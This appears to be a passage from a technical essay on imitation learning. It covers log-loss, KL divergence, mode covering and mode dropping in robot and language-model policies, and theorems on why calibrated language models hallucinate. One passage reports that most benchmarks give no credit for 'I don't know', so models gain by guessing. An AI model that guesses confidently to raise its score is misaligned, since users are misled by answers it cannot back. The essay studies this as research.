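The older analysis of behavior cloning counted mismatched actions, a measure called *indicator loss*. It bounded the shortfall by $RH$ times the fraction of mismatched steps, which made imitation look much harder for long sequences. If one token in 300 is wrong, that fraction is only 0.3%, but a 300-token letter contains one mistake on average. Foster and colleagues show that indicator loss can match log-loss when the demonstrator and every model in the class are deterministic and training finds a model with no mismatches.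 If training stops slightly short of the minimum, the shortfall can again pick up a factor of $H$ with indicator loss, but not with log-loss. Part of this difference arises because they measure indicator error per step and log-loss error per sequence. Indicator loss also can't recover the probabilities of a clerk who acts at random.

Some methods let the model act during training and ask the demonstrator what the right action would have been. Foster and colleagues prove that, with shared parameters and a well-specified class, no such method improves on log-loss imitation for every class. Asking can still help on particular problems. In an example they construct and call somewhat contrived, the demonstrator's first step is random and very complicated, but a bad first step is easy to correct at the second. A model that can ask only needs to learn the correction, while one with only recordings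 has to learn the complicated first step.

In their experiments, the demonstrators were neural networks, and the imitators had the same architecture but started from random parameters, so the model class was guaranteed to contain the demonstrator's policy. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking figure and the Atari game *Beam Rider*, and found that the shortfall hardly depended on it. In *Beam Rider* it shrank as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer games contain more examples.

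The results were less tidy on a language task, in which a small transformer had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. With a fixed number of sequences, longer strings led to more failures. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator needing a more complex network for longer strings. Their rough measure of complexity, the size of the demonstrator's weights, did grow with the horizon. This fits the theory, but they looked for the explanation after seeing the result.

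They also checked whether held-out loss predicts performance. In one training run of the walking figure, held-out log-loss followed the reward closely. When they trained with squared error instead, some models had nearly the same held-out loss but very different rewards, while the Hellinger distance still tracked the reward. In these experiments, the demonstrator and the imitator saw the same inputs, and no stray cue misled the imitator. This was not the case in the Pong experiments, where a lower held-out loss went with worse play.

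### Estimating what the records don't contain

The guarantee bounds the total error but doesn't determine where the error occurs. Much of it may involve things the demonstrator does that never appear in the records, and we can easily estimate how probable those things are.

Suppose that 20 letters from the clerk each cite one earlier case as a precedent. Case A appears seven times, B five times, C three times and D twice, while E, F and G appear once each. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next letter cites a case not on this list is the number of cases that appear exactly once, divided by the number of letters, or 3/20 = 15%. We can see why by setting aside each letter in turn and checking whether any of the other 19 cites the same case. The case is new only for the letters that cite E, F and G. The idea is Alan Turing's, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, a year after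 his paper on the logarithmic score.

The estimate works for any distribution, with an error of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ or a little more. For 20 letters the error is about 0.22, so the 15% estimate is very rough. In the pile of 100 requests without refusals, no action appears exactly once, so the estimate for unseen actions is 0, although the true probability is 1%.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of unseen precedents but doesn't identify them. If case numbers have six digits and the clerk draws on 400 real precedents, a model that has seen seven of them has 393 left to find among almost a million numbers. To match the clerk's rate of new citations, the model has to cite an unseen case 15% of the time. If it picks those case numbers at random, about 99.96% of these citations will be false.

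### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turn this into a theorem about *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements. They deliberately choose an easy setting for the model. The training documents are independent and contain no errors, each has at most one fact, and the model runs without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, like who ate what for lunch, so the data doesn't help distinguish true from false among statements that never appeared in it. All unseen statements are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common.

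The theorem needs the model to be roughly *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Similarly, if a calibrated model generates each of a group of statements with probability $z$, those statements have an average probability of $z$ in the demonstrators' writing. This is a weak requirement. A model that gives every conceivable statement the same probability meets it. Then, with probability at least 99%,

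$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{true statements}}{\text{false statements}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where the singleton rate is the Good–Turing estimate, and *miscalibration* is the total variation distance between the model and its nearest calibrated description, formed by averaging the true probabilities within groups of statements that the model treats alike.

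A calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much probability as they really have. Because it can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and almost all are false, most of that probability goes to false statements. In an office with a million letters, a singleton rate of 15% and 10,000 false citations for every real one, the lower bound on the rate of false citations is 11.3% minus the miscalibration.

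Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate, so their lower bound can't be raised much in general. The model gives equal probability to every fact in its training data and spreads a total probability equal to the Good–Turing estimate evenly over everything else. It would be useless for writing, but it shows that the data alone don't make a higher rate unavoidable.

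The theorem doesn't explain every hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that books and articles usually appear many times in a large corpus, so false references to them probably have other causes, such as limited capacity. The theorem doesn't explain arithmetic errors either, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. The condition on false statements is also hard to meet. Each person has one birthday and 364 wrong ones, which makes the third term 0.82, too large for the bound to be useful for birthdays at 99% confidence.

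### Why log-loss leads to calibration

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, handle birthdays, prompts and the answer "I don't know" by comparing writing with a yes-or-no test. The test mixes true statements, drawn as often as demonstrators make them, with an equal share of random false ones. Any language model can take it by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false statements. If $|V|$ is the number of valid ones, then

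$$\text{rate of false statements} \ge 2 \times \text{error rate on the test} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \text{miscalibration}.$$

The model gets the test wrong in two ways, and each adds to the falsehoods it writes. Every false statement it accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, so if it accepts 10% of all false statements, it writes falsehoods more than 10% of the time. If it rejects true statements that make up 10% of what demonstrators write, a calibrated model still gives the rejected statements, true and false together, a total probability of about 10%. The true ones account for little of this, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the rest goes to false ones.

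For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, the error rate again depends on the singleton rate, which now counts only prompts answered exactly once in the data. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the error rate is at least 18.0% minus the miscalibration, with 99% probability. Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient calibrated method that errs at most 20.1% of the time.

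Miscalibration is the difference between how often the model and the demonstrators produce statements to which the model assigns probability above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues show that log-loss removes it. We can multiply the probabilities of all these statements by the same factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. At a factor of 1, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the factor equals the miscalibration, up to sign. If it isn't zero, a small change in the factor lowers the loss, so a model that can make such adjustments has not yet reached its minimum loss.

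This is why reducing overfitting can produce hallucinations. A model that only repeats its training documents never makes a false statement in this setting, but it gives new true statements zero probability, so its expected loss is infinite, which is immediately clear from its held-out loss. To lower that loss, the model must give probability to statements outside its training documents, and where nothing distinguishes true from false, most of that probability goes to falsehoods. The demonstrator's own distribution is still the optimum and contains no falsehoods here, but reaching it would take an enormous amount of data.

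Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, although it isn't calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had already shown that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards.

Further training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. They suggest stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

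### Does calibration matter, and does the prediction hold?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They keep most of Kalai and Vempala's setting and look only at how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. A model that hallucinates in this setting must innovate, because the training data contain only truths. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

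Without the assumption that unseen statements are equally common on average, the error term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows with the size of the corpus until the bound rules nothing out. This left open the possibility that a large enough corpus would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava remove that term and conclude that more data alone can't eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates. More data can still reduce the total probability of unseen facts, and therefore how much a calibrated model innovates.

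The equivalence depends on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Where truths follow a pattern, a model can produce new statements that are true. Das and Srivastava cite a 2024 result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who showed that a learner given only valid strings of an unknown language can eventually produce new strings that are all valid, even when it can't identify the language.

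Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the share of false records a model generates changes with the singleton rate. They took film records from the movie database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled the singleton rate by changing how often each record was repeated, then trained simple models on 10,000 records at a time and had each model generate 10,000 new ones. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The slope is only a half, but the theorem's bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect, because the coefficients varied a lot between models and datasets.

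Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose. When they fine-tuned language models on short biographies, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucinations by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Repetition shifts the model toward facts it has already learned well, which amounts to imitating a demonstrator who repeats certain things more often than the real one. In the simple film models, hallucination instead rose at first as they repeated more examples, then returned to its starting level when they repeated all of them.

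The film models also have a weakness that more data would not fix. They are *bigram* models, which predict each item only from the one before it. After writing a genre, the model predicts the next item from the genre alone, so it can give the wrong year even for a film that appears in the records hundreds of times. Models that used more of the preceding items hallucinated less, although the relationship between hallucination and singletons stayed the same.

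## What does log-loss choose when the model cannot represent the demonstrator?

The bigram film models form a misspecified class, but log-loss training still has a definite result. The demonstrator's entropy is the same for every model, so with enough data, training that finds the minimum arrives at the member of the class with the smallest forward KL:

$$q^* = \arg\min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

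Statisticians call $q^*$ a *projection* of the demonstrator onto the class. For the model that must ask and refuse with equal probability, the projection approves 70% of requests, asks on 15% and refuses 15%, with an excess loss of 0.164 nats. It refuses fifteen times as often as the clerk, and further training doesn't change that.

### Missing behavior and wasted probability

Each action adds $p(a)\ln(p(a)/q(a))$ to the forward KL, so the forward KL grows without limit as $q(a)$ approaches zero for any action the demonstrator takes. Putting probability on actions the demonstrator never takes raises it much less. A model that matches the demonstrator's distribution half the time and spends the other half on actions the demonstrator never takes gives each of the demonstrator's actions half the right probability, so its forward KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If a demonstrator instead takes two actions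 equally often, and a model gives one of them a probability of one in a million and the other all the rest, the forward KL is 6.2 nats, even though the model puts no probability on actions the demonstrator never takes.

Reverse KL swaps these penalties. Any probability on something the demonstrator never does makes it infinite, while leaving out half of what the demonstrator does adds only ln 2. Minka's *Divergence measures and message passing* (2005) called forward KL "inclusive" and reverse KL "exclusive". Researchers now more often call forward KL *mode covering* and reverse KL *mode seeking*, where a mode is a cluster of similar behaviors that the demonstrator often produces. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode covering to forward KL's heavy penalty for assigning zero probability where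 the true process has some.

In the clerk's office, among models that must give asking and refusing the same probability, the one with the smallest reverse KL approves 86.7% of the time and asks and refuses 6.7% of the time each. Log-loss gives asking and refusing the average of the clerk's two probabilities. Reverse KL uses their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is much closer to the smaller probability.

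### Matching averages

For many common model classes, a simple rule gives the projection. An *exponential family* is a set of distributions of the form

$$q_\theta(a) = h(a)\, e^{\theta \cdot T(a) - A(\theta)},$$

where $T(a)$ is a list of features of the action, $\theta$ holds one adjustable weight per feature, $h$ is fixed, and $A(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expected log-loss is $A(\theta) - \theta \cdot \mathbb{E}_p[T(a)]$ plus a constant. The derivative of $A$ is the model's own average of the features, so the derivative of the loss is zero when

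$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[T(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{p}[T(a)].$$

This is *moment matching*. Because $A$ is convex, the matching point minimizes the loss. The model matches the average of every feature in $T$ exactly, but it may get other quantities wrong. The restricted model of the clerk has one feature, whether the clerk approved, so it matches the approval rate but divides the remaining probability wrongly.

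The output layer of a language model also has this form if we hold the earlier layers fixed. If the layer has an adjustable constant for each token, then at the minimum the model's average probability for a token, over the demonstrator's contexts, equals that token's frequency. This doesn't guarantee that the model predicts the token in the right contexts.

### Steering around an obstacle

Suppose a driver meets an obstacle in the middle of the road and goes around it on the left or the right equally often. On a scale where 0 is straight ahead, the driver's steering follows two narrow bell curves, one centered on −3 and one on +3, each with variance 0.01. The model can represent only a single bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Its expected log-loss is

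$$L(\mu, \sigma^2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[(a-\mu)^2]}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The driver's average is 0, and the average squared distance from 0 is $3^2 + 0.01 = 9.01$. So $\mathbb{E}_p[(a-\mu)^2] = 9.01 + \mu^2$, and the best mean is 0 whatever the variance. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{9.01}{2\sigma^4} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma^2 = 9.01.$$

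The model has exactly the driver's mean and variance, but it steers between −2 and +2 about 49% of the time, which the driver does less than once in $10^{23}$ decisions. Another 18% of the time, the model steers beyond −4 or +4. It lands within 0.3 of −3 or +3 only about 10% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the driver.

A bell curve fitted only to the right turns would put every left turn 60 standard deviations from its center, so each left turn would add about 1,800 nats of log-loss. *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits a single bell curve to the same two-sided target and finds that reverse KL favors one side.

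| Steering | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Between −2 and +2 | Right of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver | 0 | 0 | almost never | 50% |
| Mean 0, variance 9.01 | 2.71 | 179 | 49% | 25% |
| Mean 3, variance 0.01 | 899 | 0.69 | almost never | 100% |

If the driver goes left and right equally often, the left-only and right-only models have the same reverse KL, so which one training reaches depends on where it starts. If the driver went left 70% of the time, the left-only model would have a reverse KL of 0.36 and the right-only model 1.20. The left-only model would then have the lowest reverse KL, even though the driver goes right 30% of the time and the model never does.

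The log-loss model sometimes does things no demonstrator did, and here it hits the obstacle. Such behavior isn't always harmful. If half the staff in an office set the thermostat to 19 degrees and half to 21, a model that sometimes chooses 20 does no damage. The reverse KL model avoids the obstacle but passes it on only one side. If the drivers who turn right are a minority with their own reasons for doing so, the model never acts like them, and it has no alternative when the left side is blocked.

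Erasure is also harder to notice. An observer sees the car hit the obstacle, but a car that always turns left looks fine. Li and Malik (2018) therefore argue in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that good-looking samples are poor evidence about models that can drop modes, since a model can easily improve its samples by dropping the difficult modes.

A model that outputs a single number can't widen its distribution to cover both turns. Squared error is the log-loss of a bell curve with a fixed variance, and minimizing it makes the model steer straight ahead every time. Minimizing absolute error gives the median, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes for one common type of robot controller. When the driver turns left and right equally often, almost any value between −3 and +3 has the same average absolute error. If 51% of the turns are to the right, the best single value is 2.79,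 and the model never turns left.

A model that could represent two bell curves would make both KL divergences zero, so the choice between them would no longer matter. In *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019), Zhang, Bird and colleagues trained a neural network on seven clusters of points arranged in a circle. The network captured all seven under reverse KL, although a single bell curve would have fit only one.

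### "Against mimicry"

Sometimes the model lacks an ability that the demonstrator has, not just the right shape of distribution. In *Against mimicry*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. The idea is attractive mainly because a copycat seems never to do anything its user wouldn't, which would rule out most catastrophes. But a machine that surpasses people in many ways may fall short in others, so most realistic systems can't copy a person exactly in any rich domain.

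In Christiano's example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. Christiano argues that, under many natural definitions of imitation, the robot imitates best by failing every time. People would want it to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, even though the person never stacks them slowly.

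Christiano mentions KL divergence without specifying a direction. The conclusion follows for reverse KL, which is 3.0 nats for a robot that always fails and infinite for one that ever stacks slowly. For log-loss, whether it follows depends on what else the robot can do. If the robot can never finish in three seconds, every version has infinite forward KL, and log-loss can't rank them. If it can also rush, which produces a three-second stack 1% of the time and a collapse the other 99%, then always rushing has the lowest log-loss, about 4.2 nats above the person's entropy, because any probability on slow stacking goes to something the person never does.

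Language models face a version of this problem. If a model can't factor, a reader of the web page of factored numbers would rather see "I can't factor this" than a guess, but the page's author never writes that.

Christiano later commented that he wrote the essay mostly with "amplified" agents in mind. In his proposed training scheme, a person works with AI assistants, and developers then train a new AI to imitate the whole team. The team is likely to be more capable than the AI that copies it, so the copy would routinely fail to match it. The argument has less force for ordinary writing, where a language model can produce any text that a person can and only its probabilities may be wrong. But where people remain more capable than the AI, the argument still weakens Cohen and Hutter's premise that an advanced imitator will imitate people well.

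Christiano concluded that an agent trained by imitation may still do things its user wouldn't. He thought the sensible response was to fall back on maximizing something, such as a rater's score for how well the agent reproduces the intended behavior. That brings back the errors of a learned reward, and he thought it was also worth trying to fix direct imitation.

### Do richer robot policies solve the problem?

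One way to improve on a single bell curve is to cut the range of actions into small pieces, treat each piece as a token, and train with next-token log-loss. A model with 80 tokens for steering values from −4 to 4 can put half its probability near −3 and half near +3. *Physical AI* describes this method as standard for one family of robot models, but adds that generating long strings of action tokens one by one can be slow.

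*Diffusion* and *flow* policies instead start from random noise and transform it step by step into an action. The simplest such transformation multiplies standard bell-curve noise by 3, which gives the best single bell curve. A policy that turns left for negative noise and right for positive noise needs a transformation that rises steeply near zero. If the slope there is $s$, the probability of steering between −2 and +2 is about $1.6/s$ for large $s$, so reducing it to 1% takes a slope of about 160.

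Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, prove a general version. When the modes are far apart relative to the steepness of the transformation, a policy must leave some of them out. Covering them all requires either steep transitions or "bridges" of invalid actions between them. They trained policies on four simulated navigation tasks with several routes to the goal. A policy that predicts a single path never succeeded. The table gives the results for a flow policy.

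| Task | Routes | Steepness relative to the distance between routes | Share of noise on invalid bridges | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | negligible | 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | negligible | 0.99 |
| Radial | 16 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

On the two tasks with 16 routes, the policy covered all or nearly all the routes but often took a path between them, much like the single bell curve. The pattern across the four tasks fits the proof, but there are only four and they also differ in difficulty, so they can't establish that gentle slopes caused the failures.

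Datres and colleagues also tested policies on a surgical robot task with two valid ways to grasp tissue. The policy that averaged the two grasps never succeeded, while one that used only a single grasp succeeded 85% of the time. A success rate can therefore give no sign that a policy has lost one of the valid grasps.

Other policies use a hidden code to record which way the demonstrator went. The code must carry at least ln 2 nats of information to distinguish two equally common ways, but the usual training penalty limits how much it can carry. Datres and colleagues conclude that the default penalty in ACT, a widely used method, is likely to produce policies with only one mode.

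Most common robot benchmarks barely test how a policy handles multiple modes. Datres and colleagues estimated that five of them average between 1.0 and 1.25 modes per situation. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies with policies that predict a single action on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision. Pan and colleagues then replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples, which should fail badly if a policy sometimes goes left and sometimes right. Success dropped only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a difficult insertion task. They attribute the flow policies' advantage to computing in several supervised steps with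 noise during training, not to matching the demonstrator's distribution.

A policy can lose diversity that its demonstrations contain. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started Push-T with the block turned 180 degrees from its target, so that clockwise and counterclockwise pushes work equally well, and balanced the two directions exactly in every training batch. Over ten training runs, the standard diffusion policy still pushed in one direction in an average of 97.6% of its attempts, and that direction varied between runs. In two other tasks with four valid methods each, one method never appeared.

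The ideal denoising steps, calculated directly from the demonstrations, produced both directions about equally often under the same sampling procedure. The sampler could therefore represent both modes, but the trained network had failed to learn the steps that separate them. At the point where the two directions begin to diverge, the network responded to differences in the noise only 5.6% as strongly as the ideal steps did. In this case, imperfect training erased a mode without reverse KL.

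Pairing each action with similar noise during training raised the less common direction in Push-T from 2.4% to 35% of attempts without lowering the score. In the tasks with four methods, success fell from 100% to 93% and from 87% to 73%, mainly because the policies were still bad at the methods they had recovered. Each real-world test used a single training run.

Scarce data can have the same effect. A robot rarely sees exactly the same camera image twice, so most datasets record one action per situation. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, 2025) proposes that with little data, a diffusion policy finds the most similar training image and repeats the action recorded with it. The policy does this even when shown a picture of a cat or dog. It has memorized its training examples, like the model that memorized applicants' names.

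Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, tested this with an artificial demonstrator that chose evenly among four modes. They first fixed the dataset at 1,000 actions and varied the number per situation. With one action per situation, the policy reproduced only the recorded mode in situations it had trained on, and sampling it 100 times instead of 10 barely helped. With 100 actions per situation, it spread its probability evenly over all four modes. When the dataset grew to 100,000 actions, one per situation was enough, so more data did remove the problem in this test. Recording several actions per situation requires a demonstrator that can return to the same state, which is easy in simulation and often impossible elsewhere.

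### Smaller language models that copy larger ones

A language model's output layer can split its probability among very different next tokens, so it doesn't have to spread probability over the gap between two separate choices, as the single bell curve does. The layer still can't represent every distribution, because it computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers. A small model is also limited in how well it can adapt its probabilities to each context. Distillation gives the clearest evidence of these limits, because the teacher's probabilities are known and the student often has far fewer parameters.

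Moment matching predicts how such a student errs. The output layer turns a list of scores into probabilities, and a student can multiply all its scores by the same factor. At the minimum of the log-loss, no such change helps. This implies that the student's average entropy equals its expected log-loss, so

$$\mathrm{Ent}(q) = \mathrm{Ent}(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

with each term averaged over the teacher's contexts. A student with 0.2 nats of forward KL is exactly 0.2 nats more random than its teacher. The restricted model of the clerk obeys the same rule, with an entropy of 0.819 nats against the clerk's 0.655. Its reverse KL counterpart has 0.485, so it is less random than the clerk. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that this kind of result holds on average at the end of training, not for every token or at every step.

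A better student has a smaller KL divergence and therefore less surplus randomness, but an imperfect student always has some. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) warns that forward KL can make a student too diffuse when its capacity is limited. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds that reverse KL tends to make the student less random, although in theory it has the opposite effect if the gap between teacher and student is large enough. The paper's experiments with large language models showed no such increase in randomness on average.

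Many developers now accept the loss of variety that comes with reverse KL. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that recent methods often get better results from reverse KL, but that mode covering and mode seeking don't fully explain the size of the advantage when vocabularies are very large and students are much weaker than their teachers. The on-policy survey describes matched comparisons on mathematics in which reverse KL scored 2.45 points higher than forward KL on average, although in one setting the students' predictions had low entropy and their answers became far too long. In another study, smoothing both models' probabilities reversed the ranking of forward and reverse KL. A mathematics problem needs only one correct answer, so these scores are weak evidence about whether a student reproduces the variety of its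 teacher's answers.

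## How much probability goes to behavior that nobody demonstrated?

The single bell curve that steers into the obstacle is an extreme case of mode covering, because about 90% of its steering is something the driver almost never does. Most trained models fit their demonstrators far better, and their excess loss sets an exact limit on how much probability they can give to behavior the demonstrator never shows.

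### A limit from the excess loss

Let $B$ be a set of actions that the demonstrator never takes, and let $b$ be the total probability that the model gives to them. Now build a second model $q'$ by forbidding everything in $B$ and dividing the remaining probabilities by $1-b$, so that they add up to 1 again. For every action the demonstrator does take, $q(a) = (1-b)\,q'(a)$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q') + \ln\frac{1}{1-b}.$$

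The first term on the right is never negative, so the excess loss $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln\frac{1}{1-b}$. Solving for $b$ gives

$$b \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

If the context varies, Jensen's inequality gives the same limit for the average of $b$ over contexts.

| Excess loss (nats) | Most probability that can go to undemonstrated behavior |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
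| 0.69 | 50% |
| 2.71 (the single bell curve) | 93% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

A model within 0.001 nats of the clerk does things the clerk would never do at most once in a thousand requests. This limit covers all such behavior together, including kinds nobody thought to list.

Log loss gives a weaker penalty for putting probability on behavior that nobody demonstrated. A model that puts 1% of its probability on absurd decisions adds only 0.01 nats to its loss, which is less than half the excess loss of the model that assigns 60%, 39% and 1%. In an office with 10,000 requests, that 1% means about 100 absurd decisions.

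The limit applies to whatever unit the excess loss is measured over, such as a token or a whole letter. If a model has an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, its excess loss on a 300-token letter is 3 nats, and up to 95% of its letters could contain something no clerk would write. The limit is slightly looser for behavior that is rare rather than absent. With an excess loss of 0.022 nats, a model could refuse up to 4.7% of requests when the clerk refuses 1%.

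### Two words that belong together

Suppose a demonstrator says either "left, left" or "right, right", each half the time. The model has to choose each word without regard to the other. If it says "left" with probability $u$ as the first word and $v$ as the second, its expected log-loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(uv) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big((1-u)(1-v)\big),$$

which is lowest at $u = v = \tfrac12$. Each of the four possible pairs then has probability one quarter. The two pairs that the demonstrator says get half the probability they should, so the excess loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The other half of the model's probability goes to "left, right" and "right, left", which the demonstrator never says. At ln 2 nats the limit is exactly one half, so no smaller limit could hold for every model.

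Equality holds whenever the model gives the demonstrated behaviors the right relative proportions, because then $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q')$ is zero. For example, a model that links the words imperfectly and repeats the first word 90% of the time gives 10% to wrong pairs. Its excess loss is 0.105 nats, and 10% is again the most the limit allows at that loss.

The first model says "left" half the time in each position, as the demonstrator does, and its only error is leaving out the link between the words. Trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, make the same error on a larger scale. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a sentence from a trigram model of the *Wall Street Journal* that ends "Mexico and gram Brazil on market conditions". Short runs of it sound like financial news, but no journalist would write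 the whole sentence.

### Measuring the leak

It is usually hard to measure how much probability a language model gives to texts that people would never write, because nobody has a list of them. The one exception comes from the way text is split into tokens before training. The program that does this, most often using *byte-pair encoding*, always splits the same text the same way. GPT-2's tokenizer always turns "thanks" into a single token. The model's vocabulary also contains "tha", "n" and "ks", but "thanks" is never spelled with them in the training data. A program can check for every such impossible sequence.

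Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, prove that deleting the impossible sequences and rescaling the rest lowers the forward KL by exactly the logarithmic term above. They estimated that term for six models from 2,000 samples each. Inverting the formula gives the share of each model's generated texts that contain at least one impossible cut.

| Model | Loss removed (bits per text) | Share of texts with an impossible cut |
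|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.9 | about 73% |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.0 | about 75% |
| GPT-2 large | 1.2 | about 56% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.5 | about 65% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.8 | about 43% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.4 | about 62% |

On held-out newspaper text, these models' losses were between 160 and 201 bits per text, so the correction removed at most 1% of the loss. Such a small change is hard to notice, even though around half or more of the texts these models generate break a rule that the training data never break. The shares are high partly because generated texts can run to hundreds of tokens, which leaves many chances for an error. For GPT-2, Vieira and colleagues cut texts off at 1,024 tokens and expect the true rate to be higher.

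These slips do little harm, since a reader sees the same letters either way. They are useful for measuring how much probability the model puts on breaking a rule that has no exceptions in the data.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) measures the leak on a fixed dataset instead of on the models' own output. Blocking invalid next tokens lowered the loss of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 0.00029 nats per byte, from 1.056, and that of the 7-billion-parameter model by 0.00021, from 0.792. Over 1,000 bytes of text, this implies a chance of at least one invalid token of roughly 25% for the smaller model and 19% for the larger. The larger OLMo 2 model leaked less, but the Llama models show no steady improvement with size.

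### New sentences, wanted and unwanted

Most of a language model's useful output is new text. Nearly every 300-token letter is one that nobody has written before. A model that could only repeat its training data would retrieve text, as a search engine does. The model should write new letters that a clerk might well have written, but not letters that no clerk would write.

Only probability on the first kind lowers the expected loss, because such letters can turn up. Training, however, uses a finite set of records that contains neither kind. Hanneke and colleagues describe a neural network that had learned to write Wikipedia markup and produced links to pages called "Vatican Oriolean Diet" and "Style Mark Romanians". They could not tell without checking whether those pages existed. A model that has learned what a title looks like will produce both real and invented titles, just as it produces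 both real and invented facts of the sort that appear only once in its data.

Log-loss also doesn't depend on which undemonstrated behavior gets the wasted probability. Suppose no clerk writes insults or friendly verse. An otherwise perfect model then has the same excess loss whether it puts 1% on insults, on letters in friendly verse, or on letters better than any clerk could write.

Hanneke and colleagues therefore measure *validity*, the probability that a model's output meets some requirement, separately from how well the model covers the data. In one of their examples, a model writes mathematical formulas one character at a time, predicting each character from only the previous $n$. Fitted by maximum likelihood, it will leave some braces unmatched, because an opening brace can be more than $n$ characters back. With different parameters, the same model could close every brace within $n$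 characters and never nest braces. Its log-loss would then be infinite, because it could not write some formulas that people do, but many users would still prefer it because all its formulas would be valid.

To fix this, they let the learner submit examples to an *oracle*, such as a compiler or a human judge, that reports whether each one is invalid. They prove that a learner confined to its model class can need a number of checks that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, while one that may also output distributions outside the class needs only a polynomial number.

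If the class contains the demonstrator, and everything the demonstrator does is valid, log-loss needs no oracle. Each action that the demonstrator never takes adds its full probability $q(a)$ to the squared Hellinger distance, so the guarantee for maximum likelihood covers it directly. With a million candidate models and 100,000 sequences, the trained model gives at most 0.034% to undemonstrated behavior with 95% probability, while its shortfall on an arbitrary quality score could be as large as 1.8%. Halving the first bound takes about twice as much data, and halving the second takes about four times as much. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) proves a result of the first form and shows that no method confined to the class can do much better in general. With fewer than $1/(8\varepsilon)$ examples, there are problems where more than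 a share $\varepsilon$ of the output is invalid with probability at least 1/4.

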